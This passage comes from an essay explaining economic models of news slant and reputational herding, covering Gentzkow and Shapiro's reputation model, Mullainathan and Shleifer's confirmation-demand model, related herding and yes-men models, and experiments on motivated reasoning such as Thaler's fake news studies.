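Suppose that θ is 0.7, π is 0.8 and 20% of outlets are high quality. A high-quality outlet reports the expected state 70% of the time, which is the probability readers give that state. An honest normal outlet would report it only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because its mistakes more often contradict the expected state than confirm it. If readers expect honesty, a contrary report therefore lowers an outlet's reputation from 20% to 16.5%, and a confirming report raises it to 22%.

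A normal outlet would then prefer to confirm what readers believe. But if every normal outlet always did so, a contrary report would prove that an outlet was high-quality, and normal outlets would want to make contrary reports too. In equilibrium, confirming and contrary reports must give an outlet the same reputation, so a normal outlet reports the expected state exactly as often as a high-quality one.

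This condition determines how much normal outlets slant. Let σ be the share of contrary signals that a normal outlet misreports. Its signal favours the expected state with probability θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π), and it reports those signals truthfully. Its signal is contrary with probability θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π, and it misreports a share σ of those. Its reports of the expected state must add up to θ:

θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π) + σ[θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π] = θ

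Solving for σ gives

σ = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

In the worked case this is 0.08/0.38, so a normal outlet misreports about 21% of its contrary signals. Contrary signals make up 38% of the total, so misreporting raises the 62% to 70%. The table shows the effect over 1,000 stories.

| Outlet | Reports of the expected state when it is true (700 stories) | Reports of the expected state when it is false (300 stories) | Total |
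|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, honest | 560 | 60 | 620 |
| Normal, slanted | 589 | 111 | 700 |
| High quality | 700 | 0 | 700 |

The slanted outlet makes each report as often as the high-quality one, but it is less accurate. Given the readers' prior beliefs, slant lowers a normal outlet's expected accuracy from 80% to 78%. A reader who bought no news and trusted her prior belief would be right 70% of the time, so slant removes 2.1 of the ten percentage points that an honest normal outlet would add. The harm falls on stories where the expected state is false, which is where readers most need correcting. On those stories, a normal outlet's accuracy drops from 80% to 63%.

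A contrary report remains as credible as before, because normal outlets issue one only after a contrary signal, but a confirming report becomes less credible. A reader who knew that an outlet was normal would be 90% sure of the expected state after a confirming report if the outlet always reported honestly, but only 84% sure if it sometimes slanted.

If readers think the two states equally likely, the formula gives no slant, whereas Morris's adviser can still have a reason to lie. When the outlet's accuracy is 80%, the share of contrary signals that a normal outlet misreports rises from 9% when θ is 0.6 to 29% when θ is 0.75. Better evidence reduces this share, so with θ at 0.7, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers it to 12%. The proportion of high-quality outlets doesn't appear in the formula, so normal outlets slant just as much whether one outlet in a thousand is high quality or half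 of them are.

Without verification, other equilibria also satisfy the condition. For example, a normal outlet could ignore its signal and report the expected state at random 70% of the time (babbling). Gentzkow and Shapiro concentrate on the most informative equilibrium because even the smallest chance of verification eliminates the others. This depends on high-quality outlets always being honest. If they too could choose what to report, then in one equilibrium every outlet would report the expected state whatever its evidence. Gentzkow and Shapiro set this equilibrium aside as uninteresting and show that, of the rest, only the one with honest high-quality outlets survives small changes in behaviour.

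### How later verification limits slant

If readers always learned the truth, normal outlets would report honestly. A high-quality outlet never makes a mistake, so a false report would show that an outlet is normal and reduce its reputation to zero. A normal outlet would therefore do best to report the state it thinks more likely, which is the one its signal favours as long as its prior belief isn't too strong.

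When readers learn the truth only some of the time, an outlet has to weigh the risk of being caught misreporting against the advantage of agreeing with them. Proposition 1 of the paper states that in the only equilibrium, the outlet accurately reports every signal that favours the state readers expect. The share of contrary signals it misreports rises with readers' confidence in that state and falls as verification becomes more likely, reaching zero before verification is certain.

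The worked case shows how verification affects the outlet's incentive to report honestly. Suppose that the outlet and its readers share the same prior belief, that readers expect honest reports, and that the outlet's future profits are proportional to its reputation. After a signal that contradicts the prior belief, the outlet still sees a 37% chance that the state it expected is true. If readers never learn the truth, misreporting the signal improves its reputation by 5.5 percentage points. If they do learn the truth, a correct report brings its reputation to 23.8% and a false one brings it to zero. Misreporting then lowers its expected reputation from 15.0% to 8.8%, a loss of 6.3 points.

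The gain and the loss balance when the chance of verification is about 47%, and the outlet is honest when the chance is higher. It misreports 11.5% of its contrary signals when the chance is 25%, and about 18% when the chance is 10%. An outlet with no initial view would trust a contrary signal more, so a 28% chance would be enough to keep it honest. Outlets whose staff share the readers' beliefs are therefore more inclined to slant, even though they do not want to promote those beliefs.

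Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions, where readers soon see the result. They expect more in coverage of foreign wars, tax policy and the science of global warming, where readers may wait years to learn whether a report was accurate, or never find out.

### Why honesty could benefit both sides

A normal outlet gains very little from slanting its reports. In the worked case without verification, its reputation would average 19.9% if readers expected honesty and it reported honestly. If it slants as much as readers expect, its reputation stays at exactly 20%. But slanting makes its reporting worth about a fifth less to readers, so they will pay less for it.

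Proposition 2 states that if high-quality outlets are rare enough, and slant does not disappear as they become rarer, a rule requiring outlets to report their signals would make the outlet strictly better off and leave readers no worse off. Readers may not gain, because a monopolist can raise its price to match the improvement in its reporting. The result may not hold if high-quality outlets are common, because honest reporting helps readers identify normal outlets, so a normal outlet could lose more in future profits than it gains in current ones.

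An outlet can't get this benefit by promising to be honest. Readers never see its signal, so they can't tell whether it has kept the promise, and it would be tempted to break the promise when the signal contradicted their beliefs. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a review of the theory, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) make the result conditional on outlets being unable to commit. If outlets could commit to a reporting policy before they saw the evidence, those that cared only about profit would choose honesty, because readers in this model want honest reporting.

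### Independent rivals and sister outlets

Readers may learn the truth from a competing outlet. Gentzkow and Shapiro model this by supposing that one outlet has a scoop. The other outlets see its report, learn the true state for certain and publish their own reports. Each reader can read one of these later reports, and she is more likely to find one worth her time when there are more outlets.

The rivals report honestly because they know the truth and their own reputations are at stake. As the number of independent outlets grows, the outlet with the scoop is more likely to be exposed if it slants its report, so it slants less and eventually stops (Proposition 3). In the worked case, the truth would come out 10% of the time without rivals. If half of the readers also read a rival's report, that chance rises to 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), which is above the 47% needed for the outlet to report honestly.

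The argument depends heavily on rivals knowing the truth. A rival with only a fallible signal and the same readers would also be tempted to confirm what those readers believe, and might endorse a false story. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a rival that wanted to harm the outlet with the scoop could contradict a true report if nobody could check its claims. If the rival had to produce evidence that readers could verify, and that evidence was hard to gather, its hostility would help, because it would take the trouble only when it had an error to expose.

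Competition could also reduce the quality of the evidence. In a later review, Gentzkow and Shapiro note that some critics associate market pressure with cuts in reporting, and that some regard the BBC, which is insulated from that pressure, as especially informative. An outlet that spent less on reporting would have less accurate signals, and in the case without verification it would slant more.

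Adding outlets doesn't reduce slant if they all have the same owner. Suppose one company owns every outlet, and its outlets are either all high quality or all normal. High-quality outlets never disagree, so if two of the company's outlets contradicted each other, readers would know that all of them were normal. The other outlets therefore always confirm the scoop, whether or not it is true, and readers learn nothing from a second report. Ten outlets then slant as much as one (Proposition 4). If the outlets could differ in quality, the result would depend on how much the owner cared about each one's reputation.

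### A divided readership

Proposition 5 covers two outlets whose readers disagree. Half of the readers assign probability θ to one state, and the other half assign the same probability to the opposite state. Each reader chooses one outlet and wants only to be right about the state.

An outlet with equal numbers of both groups has no reason to slant. If readers expect honesty and never learn the truth, then with the numbers above, either report raises the outlet's reputation to 22% with half of its readers and lowers it to 16.5% with the other half. Since neither report has an advantage, even a small chance that readers will learn the truth makes honest reporting the outlet's best choice. In one equilibrium, therefore, both outlets are honest and share the readers evenly. In another, everyone reads one honest outlet, while the other, which has no readers to lose, slants its reports.

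The market can also split, with each group reading an outlet that slants towards its beliefs. This happens only if a single outlet serving one group would slant. Suppose verification is so unlikely that both outlets misreport about 21% of the signals that contradict their own readers. A reader whose prior is 0.7 then expects a normal outlet to be right 78% of the time if it slants her way and 69% of the time if it slants the other way. She would be right 70% of the time by reading nothing. She chooses the like-minded outlet because she thinks it is more accurate, and readers in the other group do the same.

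The outlets in a split market slant more as the two groups' beliefs grow further apart. They slant less as verification becomes more likely, and above a certain probability of verification, this equilibrium disappears and both groups get honest news. Below that probability, the model allows both honest reporting and two slanted outlets without determining which will occur, so differences in readers' beliefs are not enough to explain why outlets slant in different directions.

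### Readers who like confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004), in *The Market for News*, explain slant differently: readers enjoy news that agrees with them. Readers know what kind of newspaper they are buying, so newspapers have no reputation to protect. A newspaper slants mainly by choosing what to report. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, it can report growing fears of recession or an imminent turnaround, and find a distinguished economist to support either story.

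In this model, the state is a number, such as the rate of economic growth, and papers receive imperfect data about it. Readers believe the number is b, the data show d, and the paper adds a slant s to its report, so the reported number n is d + s. A reader's satisfaction falls with the square of the slant, multiplied by χ, and with the square of the distance between the report and her belief, multiplied by φ. She therefore dislikes both distortion and contradiction. The slant that best balances the two gives a report of

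n = [φ/(χ + φ)] b + [χ/(χ + φ)] d

Slant increases with readers' taste for confirmation (φ) and decreases with their dislike of distortion (χ). If φ and χ are equal, and readers expect growth of 1% but the data show 3%, the newspaper's story gives the impression of 2% growth. If φ is zero, readers want only information and newspapers don't slant, whether there is one or two. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, outlets slant even when readers want only information, because readers are unsure of an outlet's quality and outlets can't commit to a policy. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers announce their slant before they see the data.

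When all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant exactly as a monopolist would, and competition only lowers the price. A newspaper that reported the data without slant would lose its readers to the other one. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore expect inaccurate coverage of subjects on which most readers agree, such as a distrusted foreign country, no matter how many newspapers there are.

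When readers' beliefs differ, competition can make slant worse. Suppose φ and χ are both 1 and beliefs range evenly from −1 to 1. A monopolist slants towards the average belief, 0. If readers' beliefs are too far apart for it to satisfy everyone, it keeps the same slant but charges a price at which some readers stop reading. Two competing papers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's belief. They do this because being further apart reduces price competition, so each can charge 3 instead of the 2 it could charge if they slanted towards −1 and 1. A paper that moved out further on its own would lose more from departing readers than it would gain from a higher price.

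This result depends on how readers' dissatisfaction grows with distance and on papers earning their money from readers. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a similar model by Gabszewicz and co-authors in which papers also sell advertising, which makes them less extreme.

If one newspaper leaves out facts that favour the left and the other leaves out facts that favour the right, a reader who buys both can recover the whole story by comparing them. She gains nothing if all readers share a belief, because both newspapers then leave out the same facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does. But readers who compare newspapers are too rare in their model to affect what the newspapers print, so most readers still get one slanted account. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the prospect of comparison deters the outlet from slanting.

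The two theories lead to opposite advice about Al Jazeera, which American officials accused of anti-American bias in the early 2000s. Gentzkow wanted more independent news in Arabic. In Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, he argued that if an Arabic CNN were reliable, "anyone who wants to contradict that source would be taking a risk". Mullainathan and Shleifer warned that new Western channels would attract mainly people who already sympathised with them. Al Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme to keep its remaining viewers.

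### Telling the two explanations apart

Both theories predict that outlets will slant towards their audience's beliefs and that people will think better of outlets that agree with them, so evidence of either pattern can't distinguish the theories. Both papers cite the same 1979 experiment in support, in which people judged studies of the death penalty more convincing when the results matched their views. The theories make different predictions about what happens when the market changes.

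| Change | If outlets want to look accurate | If readers like confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The truth comes out more often | Less slant | Same slant, unless slanting becomes more costly |
| An independent rival enters, and readers share a belief | Less slant | Same slant at a lower price |
| The outlet's evidence becomes almost perfect | Slant disappears | Same slant |
| The outlet can guarantee honesty | Readers will pay more | Readers will pay less |

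Sports coverage offers a direct test of the two theories. Fans enjoy hearing that their team will win, so Mullainathan and Shleifer expect local papers to favour local teams. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect little favouritism in predictions, because everyone knows the score by the end of the game. They tested this with newspaper columnists' picks. Weather forecasts are a weaker test, because people act on them and bear the consequences, so they may want accurate forecasts even if they enjoy having their beliefs confirmed on other subjects.

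Even clear evidence that verification reduces slant wouldn't refute the second theory. Mullainathan and Shleifer allow slanting to harm the newspaper instead of its readers, for instance by damaging its reputation. If this harm is greater when the truth soon comes out, their model also predicts less slant in sports and weather. The model could then include Gentzkow and Shapiro's mechanism as one of the things that restrain a newspaper from indulging its readers.

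A merger of two rival outlets would distinguish the theories more clearly. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a merger removes an independent check, so slant should stay the same or increase. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's, an owner of two papers with divided readers no longer has to soften price competition between them, so it would still offer each side a slanted paper, but not one more extreme than that side's most extreme readers. The comparison is imperfect because Gentzkow and Shapiro analyse joint ownership only for readers who share a belief.

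One could also ask readers to choose between an outlet they know to be honest and one they know slants their way. Readers who want accuracy would choose the honest outlet, while those with a strong enough taste for confirmation would choose the other. The choice would have to involve simple facts because, as Gentzkow and colleagues explain, readers can have a good reason to prefer a like-minded source when an outlet must reduce evidence to a verdict, such as an endorsement. A conservative who would vote for a left-wing candidate only on strong evidence gets more use from a paper that applies the same standard to its endorsements. She would choose that paper even if she had no taste for confirmation and no doubt about either paper's competence.

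## How this differs from herding to look competent

Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlet belongs to a family of models in which people doubt an expert's ability but not the expert's motives. In Morris's model, people doubt the adviser's motives. Experts whose ability is in doubt try to look competent by herding, which means reporting what is expected or what others have already said.

### Why the expected report looks clever

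*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a single expert who receives a signal and makes a report. The audience then learns the truth and judges her ability. She cares only about this judgement, and in the basic version she doesn't know her own ability.

Suppose half of all experts are able and get a correct signal 90% of the time. The other half are right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so the average accuracy is 70%. If the audience expects honest reports, it will put the probability that an expert is able at 64% (0.45/0.70) if she turns out to be right and 17% (0.05/0.30) if she turns out to be wrong. These probabilities don't depend on which state she reported, so she does best to report the state she thinks more likely.

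That state can differ from the one her signal indicates. If she and the audience start out 60% sure of the expected state, a contrary signal lowers her estimate to 39%, and she reports what the signal indicates. If they start out 80% sure, the same signal lowers it only to 63%, so she still reports the expected state because it remains more likely. Honest reporting is possible in this model only if the prior belief is no stronger than the average signal, which here means 70%. Beyond that point the only equilibrium is babbling, because the audience knows that every expert would like to report the expected state.

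An expert who reports the likelier state is giving her real opinion, but she is hiding evidence that would be useful in combination with other people's. If the prior belief in a state were 80% and three of these experts independently received signals against it, that state would be only 24% likely, but all three would still report it.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an outlet can slant its report even when its signal is stronger than the prior belief, because its readers may never learn the truth. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the expert's report is always checked against the truth eventually, so she departs from her signal only when the expected answer is more likely to be right.

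When answers can fall anywhere on a continuous range, an adviser who wants to look competent will not report her evidence exactly in all but special cases. Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, an analyst's evidence points to 5%, and she gives the two equal weight. Her best estimate is then 3.5%. Able analysts tend to have evidence close to the truth, so she wants the audience to think hers pointed to 3.5%. If the audience corrected for this, she would change her report again to leave the same impression, so they could not recover the original figure. She can still honestly report something vaguer, such as whether her evidence was above or below 2%.

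An audience that understands all this isn't misled on average, but it learns less than the expert knows. The experts don't gain either if they value reputation in proportion to its level, because their average reputation doesn't change. Making them compete to look better than one another doesn't help, as long as their signals are independent and each wants the highest expected payoff. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, by contrast, competition reduces slant because rivals expose the truth.

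The result changes if the expert knows her own ability. When the prior belief is 80%, an able expert with a contrary signal now thinks the expected state is only 31% likely, so she is willing to contradict the audience. A poor expert knows that her signal is worthless, so the expected report is her safest choice. But if only able experts ever contradicted the audience, a contrary report would prove ability even when it turned out to be wrong, and poor experts would want to make one. In equilibrium they sometimes do, like the normal outlets in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

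### Copying earlier decisions

An audience's expectations can also depend on what other experts have just done. In an earlier model, from Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers copy each other's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is wasteful for society but can be rational for managers who care about their reputations in the labour market.

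Each manager in the model is either smart or dumb and doesn't know which. Smart managers tend to receive similar signals because they see parts of the same truth, while dumb managers see unrelated noise. For any given outcome, a manager therefore looks smarter if he made the same choice as the manager before him. If the investment fails, both could have been misled by something no smart manager could have predicted. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes this as sharing the blame.

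Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required this similarity between smart managers' signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. Herding requires the similarity only under a special assumption about the prior belief, which in the symmetric case is that success and failure are exactly equally likely.

To see why, suppose managers' signals are right 70% of the time on average, as in the example above, and an investment has a 60% chance of success. The first manager gets a good signal and invests, so anyone watching now puts the chance of success at 78%. The second gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so his estimate is 60% again, and he invests because success is still more likely than failure. Nobody learns anything from his decision, so the third manager faces the same choice and also invests.

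If success earned 1 and failure lost 2, this investment would lose 0.2 on average given both signals. An investor who saw both would refuse it, but the second manager cares more about being right than about making money. People also copy one another for reasons unrelated to reputation, when earlier choices are better evidence than their own signals. But an investor with the second manager's information who was using her own money would not copy the first manager here, because she would bear the loss.

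One remedy is to ask managers for their opinions before they hear each other's. With a prior belief of 60%, the second manager would then have reported his bad signal.

### Yes-men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, applies a similar argument to the workplace. To motivate effort, a firm pays its employees according to a supervisor's subjective assessment. This gives them a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion, even though nobody suspects them of having an agenda.

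An example shows how the firm's wish for effort leads to conformity. Suppose the supervisor's opinion on a question is right 70% of the time. An employee who investigates carefully is right 90% of the time, and one who doesn't investigate is right half the time. The careful employee agrees with the supervisor in 66% of cases and the careless one in 50%. Agreement is therefore a sign of effort, and rewarding it encourages people to investigate. But an employee who can guess what the supervisor thinks can earn the reward by repeating it.

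Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest, even though the pay was meant to encourage effort. He also finds that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

### A laboratory test

Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely know what an expert knew, so it is hard to tell whether she misreported. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved this problem by supplying the information themselves. Their main experiment had 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan, who played either reporters or evaluators for 64 rounds, with new pairings in each round.

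In every round, the reporter received a ball with a blue or orange shell and a hidden blue or orange core. The ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. The shell always matched the core in the informative urn and gave no clue to it in the uninformative one. Reporters had to report a blue shell truthfully but could report an orange one as blue, and they chose whether to do so before seeing the ball. The evaluator heard the report, saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, while evaluators had an incentive to make it accurate.

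The core was blue rather than orange with a probability of 60% in half the rounds and 80% in the other half. When the shell was orange, the core had a 33% chance of being blue in the 60% rounds and a 57% chance in the 80% rounds. If evaluators trusted the reports, a reporter with an orange shell should therefore have told the truth in the 60% rounds and said "blue" in the 80% rounds. Always saying "blue" is also an equilibrium in the 60% rounds, if evaluators expect it.

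Once participants had some experience, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time in the 60% rounds and 37% of the time in the 80% rounds. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts, but only 15% of reporters mostly told the truth in the 60% rounds and mostly misreported in the 80% rounds. About 41% mostly misreported orange shells in both, and 30% mostly told the truth in both, perhaps because they disliked lying.

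Evaluators misjudged how reporters' behaviour changed between conditions. More reporters hid orange shells in the 80% rounds, so a wrong "blue" report should have counted less against them there, but evaluators punished it more. On average, they gave such a reporter a 30% chance of having drawn from the informative urn, when reporters' actual behaviour implied 44%.

Meloso and colleagues then gave another 47 participants computerised evaluators programmed to treat every report as true. Truthful choices rose to about 66% in the 60% rounds and hardly changed in the 80% rounds. Another 48 participants, whose computerised evaluators started neutral and learned from the reports they received, were no more truthful than those facing humans. Trust seems to make people more honest when telling the truth is also their best strategy, but reporters who don't yet behave consistently give evaluators little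 reason to trust them.

In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate they turn out to be, not by what they advise. This is sensible when the answer is uncertain, but evaluators in the 80% rounds always saw the core, and most reporters still chose to hide orange shells. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about suspected bias, because no reporter could have had an agenda.

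### Doubts about competence and doubts about motives

Meloso and colleagues list Gentzkow and Shapiro's model among the variants of the game they tested. The table compares the competence models with Morris's.

| Who reports | What the audience doubts | Where reports shift | Effect of being proved right | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or news outlet (Ottaviani and Sørensen; Gentzkow and Shapiro) | Accuracy of information | Towards what the audience expects | Reputation rises | Let the audience learn the truth and judge by accuracy |
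| Manager deciding after others (Scharfstein and Stein) | Ability | Towards earlier choices | Reputation is better if earlier managers chose the same | Ask for opinions separately |
| Employee (Prendergast) | Effort | Towards the supervisor's opinion | No effect if the supervisor never sees the truth | Tie pay less closely to her assessment |
| Adviser suspected of bias (Morris) | Motives | Away from the suspected bias | Reputation still falls if the report fits the suspected bias | Stop judging her motives by her reports, or have her commit in advance to what she will disclose |

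The effect of being proved right matters most when choosing a remedy. An expert whose ability is in doubt can welcome a check on her accuracy, because being right raises her reputation, from 50% to 64% in the example above. The same check protects Morris's social scientist less, because a racist can also be right about the policy.

Economists also use "pandering" for problems that belong in neither group. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole use it for elected politicians who choose popular policies to stay in office, whereas an adviser only reports and leaves the decision to someone else. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser recommends a project that looks good to the decision maker, even when both would be better off with another one. She does this because the decision maker might otherwise reject every project, an outcome she values less than he does, and not to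 protect her reputation.

### When looking unbiased means agreeing with the audience

An adviser who wants to look unbiased may still tell the audience what it already believes. Whether this happens depends on how the audience expects a biased adviser to behave. The figures below illustrate this and do not come from a published model. They leave out later verification and assume that honest sources haven't yet adjusted their reports to protect their reputations.

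Suppose a reader is 70% sure of some claim and thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is honest. An honest source reports its evidence, which is right 80% of the time, so it agrees with him 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and contradicts him 38% of the time. A biased source ignores its evidence. The table shows his trust in the source, meaning the probability he gives to its being honest, after one report.

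| What a biased source would do | Trust after a contrary report | Trust after an agreeing report |
|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the reader | 60% | 100% |
| Lean for or against his view, with equal probability | 75% | 83% |
| Always agree with the reader | 100% | 71% |

The 60% in the top row, for example, is (0.8 × 0.38) / (0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 1).

A conservative who suspects a newspaper of liberal bias often fits the top row. The newspaper can reassure him by confirming what he thinks, so wanting to look unbiased and wanting to look accurate push its reports in the same direction. A manager who suspects her staff of being yes-men fits the bottom row, because an employee can show his independence by contradicting her. Morris's policy maker would also fit the bottom row if he already leaned against affirmative action. A racist adviser would agree with him, so the social scientist would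 look less biased if she disagreed.

A contrary report lowers trust if biased sources are more likely than honest ones to make it. With these figures, this happens when more than 38% of biased sources lean against the reader. The threshold falls as he becomes more confident, because he then expects honest sources to contradict him less often. It would be 26% if he were 90% sure of the claim.

When biased sources are equally likely to lean either way, a single report from one of them is right half the time. From that report, the reader can't tell the source from an honest one that is guessing, so he is really judging accuracy, which he can judge only by his own belief. Matthew Gentzkow, Michael Wong and Allen Zhang study a related problem in which people learn how far to trust sources by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning. They find that small biases in this reasoning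 can lead to large differences in which sources people trust.

Later verification would remove the incentive to agree with the reader in this case, as it does in Morris's version with two opposite biases, even though this reader starts out favouring one side. If he always learned the truth, a source with contrary evidence would expect a reputation of 77% if it reported that evidence and 71% if it confirmed his belief. Verification would help little if biased sources always contradicted him, because a contrary report would lower his trust even if it proved correct.

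A longer record can also change the incentive. Suppose a source reports on two unrelated claims, and the reader is 70% sure of each but never learns the truth. Biased sources are equally likely to lean for or against him, but each leans the same way both times. If the first report agrees with him, his confidence that the source is honest rises from 80% to 83%. If the second also agrees, it falls to 75%, because a source biased in his favour would have agreed both times. One report on each side would prove the source honest, so a source that has agreed with him once will look less biased if it contradicts him the second time, whatever its evidence shows.

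## Experiments: how audiences judge sources, and how senders respond

Gentzkow and Shapiro cite the same death penalty experiment as Mullainathan and Shleifer. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates, some for capital punishment and some against it, two studies on whether it deters crime. One study seemed to confirm what the student already believed about deterrence, and the other seemed to refute it. Both supporters and opponents rated the results and methods of the study that agreed with them as more convincing.

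An impartial reader could give the same ratings, even though they look like wishful thinking. Suppose a student is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She believes that half of all studies are sound, meaning that they reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that the other half do no better than a coin toss. She therefore expects a sound study to find deterrence 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and an unsound one to find it 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should put the chance that a study is sound at 60% if it finds deterrence and 34% if it doesn't. A student who is equally sure that the death penalty does not deter murder should reverse the two ratings.

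She shouldn't become more confident, though, because the two studies are equally reliable on average and point in opposite directions. After reading both, she should still be 80% sure. This simple account can't explain why both camps would grow more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. The 1979 experiment is famous for showing that effect, but later researchers found it less reliably than the difference in ratings. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people strongly favoured essays that agreed with them. On capital punishment, participants also reported that their attitudes had polarized. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes moving from a moderate position to an extreme one from moving from a neutral position to a moderate one. It counts only the first as genuine polarization, and concludes that this is real but infrequent.

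Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker. This need not be motivated reasoning, which means distorting one's reading of evidence toward a conclusion one would like to be true, because someone who thinks a conclusion is false has good reason to expect a flaw in the argument for it.

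Readers who follow Bayes' rule distrust a report only to the extent that it conflicts with their beliefs, so in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model an outlet has no reason to slant its reports when readers think both states equally likely. If readers are also motivated reasoners, who trust whatever they would like to be true, an outlet can gain by pleasing them even on questions where they have no opinion. Bayesian readers who understand an adviser's incentives are also right on average, whereas motivated reasoners may be wrong in a direction that the adviser can predict.

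### A message that tells a Bayesian nothing

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, separates the two explanations by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. In one question, participants read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. They then guessed the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency, giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then told each participant that the answer was either greater or less than their guess.

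The message came from either True News, which always told the truth, or Fake News, which always gave the wrong answer. Participants didn't know which source had sent their message, and they earned more if they judged this accurately.

Suppose a participant guesses 50 and reads that the answer is greater. True News would send this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 50. She considers these two cases equally likely, so the message should not change her opinion of the source. The same is true of the opposite message and of any other guess, because the computer compares the answer with each person's own guess. This removes the difficulty with the death penalty experiment, where people's beliefs matched their wishes.

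Thaler describes motivated reasoning as an extra factor in Bayes' rule:

odds that the source is truthful = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The likelihood ratio compares how often the two sources would send this message, and in this design it equals one. The motive factor is above one if the person wants the message to be true and below one if she wants it to be false. A Bayesian's motive factor is one for every message.

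Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 1,300 who finished, 987 passed the attention checks, and the main analysis uses the 897 of those who preferred one party to the other. On nine political questions, these participants rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that suited the other party. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine questions and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, the ratings fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and confirmed the results.

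The design's weak point is its reliance on people's guesses. Someone who guesses 50 but thinks the answer is probably higher has good reason to trust a message that says "greater". Thaler checked for this and found that people with such lopsided beliefs did not account for the result.

If the average ratings for welcome and unwelcome messages were equally far from 50%, a gap of 9 points would put them at about 54.5% and 45.5%. This is a motive factor of about 1.2, which is weak evidence by most standards. In the death penalty example, a perfectly impartial reader rated the two studies 26 points apart. The experiment does show wishful thinking, but ordinary differences in belief can easily produce larger gaps in trust.

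Small distortions can still add up. Thaler's participants trusted Fake News more than True News on the political questions. He argues that their earlier guesses already reflected what they wanted to believe, so they tended to like the false messages, which pushed them further from the right answer. When he let half the participants guess again, they more often moved away from the average guess than toward it, even though the messages gave them no information.

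In *Sorting Fact from Fiction When Reasoning Is Motivated*, Kartal, Cefala and colleagues report a survey experiment on subjects such as climate change and public health. They found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their own position. On some topics, however, higher ability made motivated judgements worse.

Motivated reasoning also affects how people treat a source that may be withholding information. Hagenbach and Saucet, in *Motivated Skepticism*, ran games in which the sender chose what to disclose and the receiver ought to have been suspicious. Receivers were less suspicious than usual when suspicion would have led them to an unflattering conclusion about themselves, but no more suspicious than usual when it would have led to a flattering one. In Orzach's model, the pressure to disclose depends on listeners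 drawing the right conclusion from an adviser's silence, so audiences like these would weaken it.

### The same broadcast, hostile to both sides

Thaler's participants judged whether a source was truthful. They had no reason to think it favoured a party, because Fake News gave wrong answers regardless of which party those answers helped. Vallone, Ross and Lepper had earlier asked people about bias directly in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). They showed the same television news coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers. Each group thought the programmes and the people who made them were biased against its own side.

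The groups disagreed partly because they had different ideas of fair coverage. If a viewer thinks one side is clearly right, a programme that treats both sides equally seems to favour the other. The groups also remembered the coverage differently, each recalling more negative than positive references to its own side. Viewers who knew more about the crisis saw more bias.

These viewers thought that the broadcaster leaned against them, like the conservative who suspects a newspaper of liberal bias, so it could reassure either group by moving toward that group's view. But with both groups watching, any move that reassured one would confirm the other's suspicions. The researchers held the coverage fixed and measured only how people saw it, so they couldn't test whether broadcasters shift their coverage to reassure viewers.

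### Paying senders to seem truthful

In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) tested whether people tell an audience what it wants to hear when they need its trust. The 2023 version of the paper describes two experiments, and the 2025 version reports the same main findings. The larger experiment had 750 American social media users, half of them Democrats or leaning Democratic and half Republicans. Thaler made 375 participants senders, who act as advisers, and the rest receivers, who act as the audience.

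In one question, participants learned the rate of violent felonies among US citizens in Texas and had to say whether the rate among undocumented immigrants was higher or lower. Each round had three steps:

1. The receiver stated how likely each answer was, in steps of ten percentage points.
2. The sender learned the correct answer and chose whether to send a true or a false message. She made this choice separately for each of the 11 beliefs that the receiver could have stated.
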